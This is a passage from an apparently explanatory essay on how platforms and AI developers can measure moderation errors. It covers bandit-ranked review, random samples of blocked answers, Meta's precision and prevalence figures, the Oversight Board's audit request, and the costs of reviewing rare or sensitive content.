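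In an August 2021 test, reviewers working from this ranking removed content that scored 13 percent higher on Meta's own measure, which combines severity and expected views. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 25.2 percent, so the true gain could be very small. The test did not measure whether the resulting labels made better training data.

The algorithm also can't replace random review. Meta automatically removed unambiguous violations before they reached the bandit, so it never selected wrongly removed posts for review. The algorithm multiplies the models' scores, so a post that every model scores at zero gets a severity of zero, however uncertain those scores are. It also always picks the highest-ranked posts, so there are no known selection probabilities with which to weight the labels.

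Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, also object that this kind of optimism considers how much a review would improve the decision on the current post, but not how much the label would improve decisions on later ones. Their algorithm therefore adds a second queue for posts whose labels would help future classification. Reviewers take from this queue first, but it never holds more than one post, so it can't use up their time. Lykouris and Weng support this design with proofs and simulations in which reviewers always see the true answer.

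*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes a moderation problem in which the program either removes a post automatically or requests a human review, which is closer to the leaflet case. A developer could use such an algorithm to find uncertain blocks, and also review a small random sample of blocks to look for high-confidence errors.

### Reading a blocked answer and releasing it

Random review of text leaves every block in place, because a reviewer can read a blocked answer without releasing it.

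If the developer released a random 20 of the 2,000 blocked answers each week as an experiment, about 18 users would receive forbidden dosing advice so that the developer could learn about two wrong blocks. Users have not agreed to that risk, and a parent who acts on the advice may also put a child at risk. The developer might also learn little, since most users never report what happened next.

A release can still provide information that reading cannot, such as the user's next message or the consequences of an AI system's action. Testers who have agreed to take part can supply some of this information without exposing the public. If a real release is necessary, a developer could limit it to minor rules and scores near the threshold, and set a maximum number of releases in advance. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) notes that in lending and similar decisions, accepting everyone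 in an initial phase produces many wrong acceptances at once, whereas exploring a little in every round limits how many occur in each.

Reading can't show whether the policy itself is too strict. If it is, reviewers will confirm blocks that did users no good.

### What platforms measure

Published examples of random sampling come mostly from social networks. Facebook (2019) said it measures prevalence by labelling a sample of the content people see to find how much of it should not be there. By 2023, only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures, according to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023). The closest example for AI is OpenAI's early moderation system, whose engineers labelled some randomly chosen production data.

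Prevalence samples can find violations that classifiers miss and users don't report. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. But these samples are drawn from content that somebody viewed, so they never include posts that a system removes before anyone sees them. They can measure how much the classifier misses, but not how often it wrongly blocks posts immediately.

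*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook's engineers, presents a simulator of the company's review queues. One case study examines a way to check the classifier's own detections. A program regularly selected content based on its type, its views and whether its violation score was below a threshold, then sent it to people for validation. As the share of jobs used for validation grew, the rate of misclassified severe content fell. The plotted data are simulated and the vertical axis values are disguised, so the study shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size. The selection also differs from a random draw because content scored above the threshold has no chance of validation.

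According to Meta's *Precision*, the company now estimates the accuracy of its removals by having people label a sample of the content it acted on, sometimes with a second labeller and a third to break ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, so up to one removal in ten on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram could have been wrong. According to the same report, less than 0.1 percent of all content was removed incorrectly. This is consistent with the precision figures because Meta removed less than 1 percent of all content.

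Social Media Today points out that a company will make fewer mistaken removals if it removes less. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so a change in volume alone does not affect it, but a company can raise it by removing only the most obvious violations. Checking whether the company is missing more of the less obvious ones requires the prevalence figures. Meta's figure also combines automatic decisions with reviewers' decisions across all policies, so a cluster of errors like the leaflet answers would not show up in the total.

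Measurement is becoming more automated. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports. Random sampling would not reveal errors that the measuring model shares with the enforcement model unless people also labelled part of the sample.

### The Oversight Board's request for an audit

In January 2021, the Oversight Board overturned the automatic removal of an Instagram post that showed symptoms of breast cancer. The Board in effect recommended random review of automatic removals, asking the company to "continuously analyze a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions" and use the results to reverse mistakes and learn from them.

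Meta's *2020-004-IG-UA*, the page on which the company answered the Board's recommendations, contains no separate reply to this one. Meta promised more training data and more human review where its systems were less certain. It explained that posts about breast cancer are rare compared with nudity that breaks the rules, so its models had few examples from which to learn the exception. Extra review of uncertain cases would not reach posts that the model confidently gets wrong. Clegg (2021) added in *Facebook's Response to the Oversight Board's First Set of Recommendations* that the company typically starts automatic removal only when it is at least as accurate as reviewers. Such a test gives little information about errors that appear later, or about rare kinds of post.

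The Oversight Board's tracking table lists the audit among measures that Meta reported carrying out or already having in place, but published no information to demonstrate. The Board was harsher in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (May 2025), where it said Meta had merged the audit with a different recommendation, on detecting text in images, and had not addressed the audit. That decision concerned 15 more breast cancer posts that Meta had removed and then restored once the Board asked about them. Meta did report progress on detection, saying that in four weeks of 2023 its improvements sent about 1,000 items to human review that it would previously have removed.

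The precision figures that Meta began to publish later that year partly meet the Board's request, since they are based on samples of removals. But Meta does not report precision separately for automatic removals. In describing its method, Meta also doesn't say whether it restores the wrongly removed posts in the sample or trains on the corrected labels, which was the other half of the recommendation.

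### Rare violations, cost and exposure

The strongest practical objection to random review is that it finds very little. For *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 30,000 randomly chosen Nigerian tweets. Those 90,000 readings found roughly 48 hateful tweets, about 0.16 percent of the sample. Choosing tweets by keywords or by a classifier's score would have found far more hateful ones.

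Those 48 tweets were unusually informative, however. About 94 percent of them contained none of the keywords the researchers had used to select other training examples. Models that scored 83 to 90 percent in average precision on the usual test sets reached only 34 percent on the random sample. Part of that drop occurs because violations are rarer in the random sample, which lowers precision even if the model ranks tweets equally well. But the random sample reflects the conditions in which a platform would use the model.

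A review that finds no violations still puts an upper limit on their rate. If none of 900 released answers breaks the policy, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.33 percent, or 300 of the 90,000. Meta likewise reports only an upper limit for the rarest types of violation. For a catastrophic kind of answer, a limit of 300 a week would be too high, and a developer would need targeted tests as well.

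The 1,000 extra readings in the example add an eighth to the reviewers' weekly load. If the developer makes room for them by cutting 1,000 readings from the review band, that many flagged answers go unread, including about 375 violations. Lykouris and Weng also warn that setting aside reviewers only for labelling can waste capacity when the number of incoming posts varies. A developer could draw the sample in advance and have reviewers work through it at quiet times, provided they finish it. If they skip the long or difficult answers, the recorded probabilities no longer match the actual chances of review.

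Blocked material can harm the people who review it. This is a minor concern in the medical example, but a sample of images blocked for violence would be mostly violent images, probably the worst ones. The developer can sample such categories at a lower rate, blur images until the reviewer needs to see them, and limit how many one person judges in a day. Not sampling a category at all would protect reviewers completely, but the developer would never discover a wrong block in it.

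Privacy is harder to protect when reviewing released answers. About 891 of the 900 released answers broke no rule, so a reviewer could be reading a stranger's question about their health with no reason to suspect a violation. Engineers can remove names, show reviewers only as much of the conversation as the policy question requires, and delete the copies soon afterwards. Asking users for permission would be more respectful, but users who refuse would have a selection probability of zero, so the estimate would cover only those who agree. People with the most sensitive questions may be the least likely to agree.
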